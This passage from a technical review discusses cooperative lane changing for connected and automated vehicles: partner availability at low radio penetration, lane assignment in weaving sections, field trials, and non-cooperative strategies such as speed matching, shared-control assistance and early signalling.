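FORESEE does not open gaps, and many of its vehicles could not make a desired lane change. This became more common as density rose, until all lanes were slow. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues suggest adding coordinated gap opening but warn that braking to make room can itself disturb dense traffic.

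### When only some vehicles cooperate

A cooperative lane change needs at least two vehicles with radios, the one changing lanes and its new follower, and the follower must cooperate by making room. If 20% of vehicles have radios and the car can request a gap only from the nearest follower, both are equipped in 4% of cases. If 50% have radios, the figure is 25%.

A connected car is more likely to find a partner if it can choose among several possible followers. When 20% of vehicles are connected, at least one of five possible followers is connected in 67% of cases. But at 18 vehicles per kilometre, five vehicles occupy about 280 m of lane, so the car may have to drop back a long way or wait for its partner to catch up.

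The studies contain little about this transition. Chavez Armijos and colleagues leave traffic with human drivers to future work. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues simulated a 50% share and report that the benefits persisted, but the only result they show for that share is that vehicles still sorted themselves into lanes, though less clearly.

Wang and colleagues examine weaving sections with both human-driven and automated vehicles. A driver passing through can stay in the lane that entering and leaving vehicles disrupt, or move to the next one. Human drivers choose whichever lane is faster for them, and together they cause more total delay than necessary. In the study, a central controller then assigns the automated vehicles to lanes to minimise total delay for all vehicles.

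In one study, as the share of automated vehicles rose, total delay stayed the same over wide ranges and fell only at certain thresholds, because human drivers responded to what the automated vehicles did.

Suppose that 60 of 100 drivers stay in the lane and 40 move over when each acts in their own interest, and that total delay would be lowest if 70 stayed. If 30 automated vehicles all stay, the lane becomes a little less attractive to human drivers, and more of them move over until 60 vehicles in total remain, the same number as before. The automated vehicles can raise that number only if there are more than 60 of them.

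Wang and colleagues fitted their model to simulations of light traffic (1,400 vehicles an hour across three lanes) and say that it suits uncongested roads. It may therefore not apply when queues form, when a capacity drop could make lane choice most important.

According to Ioannou and Monteiro, Raboy and colleagues (2017) successfully tested, on real vehicles, a method in which the follower's cruise control switches to a longer time gap to let another car in. Wang and colleagues cite trials by Du and colleagues (2020) and Fan and colleagues (2025), and describe prototype automated vehicles that coordinated lane changes in live traffic and helped human drivers to merge (Adebisi and colleagues, 2020). These accounts show that vehicles can carry out the manoeuvre, but they give no measurements of its effect on throughput or on traffic further back.

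### What a car can do without a radio link

A car that cannot communicate can still reduce the slowdown it causes by matching the speed of the target lane first. When a follower approaches at 130 km/h, a car that accelerates from 100 to 120 km/h before crossing the line reduces the critical distance from 43 to 36 m, and the follower has to slow by 10 km/h instead of 30. At 1 m/s², the acceleration takes 5.6 s. If the car is behind a lorry at 85 km/h, it gets 39 m closer to the lorry in that time, so it needs that much extra room at the start.

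*Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) simulates an assistant that uses only sensors to prepare a gap. The driver keeps using the pedals, and the system adds its own acceleration or braking to the driver's. It accounts for the vehicles ahead and behind in the target lane, neither of which has to cooperate.

The researchers made the new leader brake and recover, then divided the size of the new follower's speed fluctuations by the size of the leader's. The ratio averaged 1.59 with the driver alone, which means the disturbance grew, and 0.86 with full assistance. In an example run, the gaps became long enough after 4.6 s instead of 7.5 s.

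However, full assistance supplied about three quarters of the total control effort, leaving the driver with little influence, so Wu and colleagues added a penalty for interventions by the system. A small penalty improved the ratio slightly, to about 0.80. A large penalty cut the system's share of the effort to 43%, but it also raised the ratio above its value under full assistance and lengthened the lane change. They favour an intermediate penalty.

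In two situations from the helicopter recordings of Chicago traffic, the assistant found a gap sooner than level 2 cars did, after 5.9 s instead of 7.2 s and after 6.3 s instead of 9.3 s. But the following vehicle's speed fluctuated more, with ratios of 0.93 instead of 0.86 and 0.94 instead of 0.65. Speeds were low, around 25 km/h at the start, and the simulation covered only the preparation of the gap, not the sideways movement.

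Signalling early is the closest substitute for a radio request, although the car gets no reply. If the car indicates for seven seconds, the usual maximum under Regulation 171, a willing driver would have time to open the 16 m in the first example at 1.3 m/s². But the driver behind may ignore the signal or close the gap.

A car can usually change lanes without help from others, because its map shows where it has to leave the motorway and it can start looking for an opening early. In the earlier example of a car at 80 km/h beside a lane at 100 km/h, a usable opening passes about once every 670 m the car travels. If the car starts looking 500 m before the last point where it can change lanes, it finds at least one opening in about 53% of cases. If it starts 2 km before, this rises to 95%, with the same rear gap and no requests for other vehicles to slow down.
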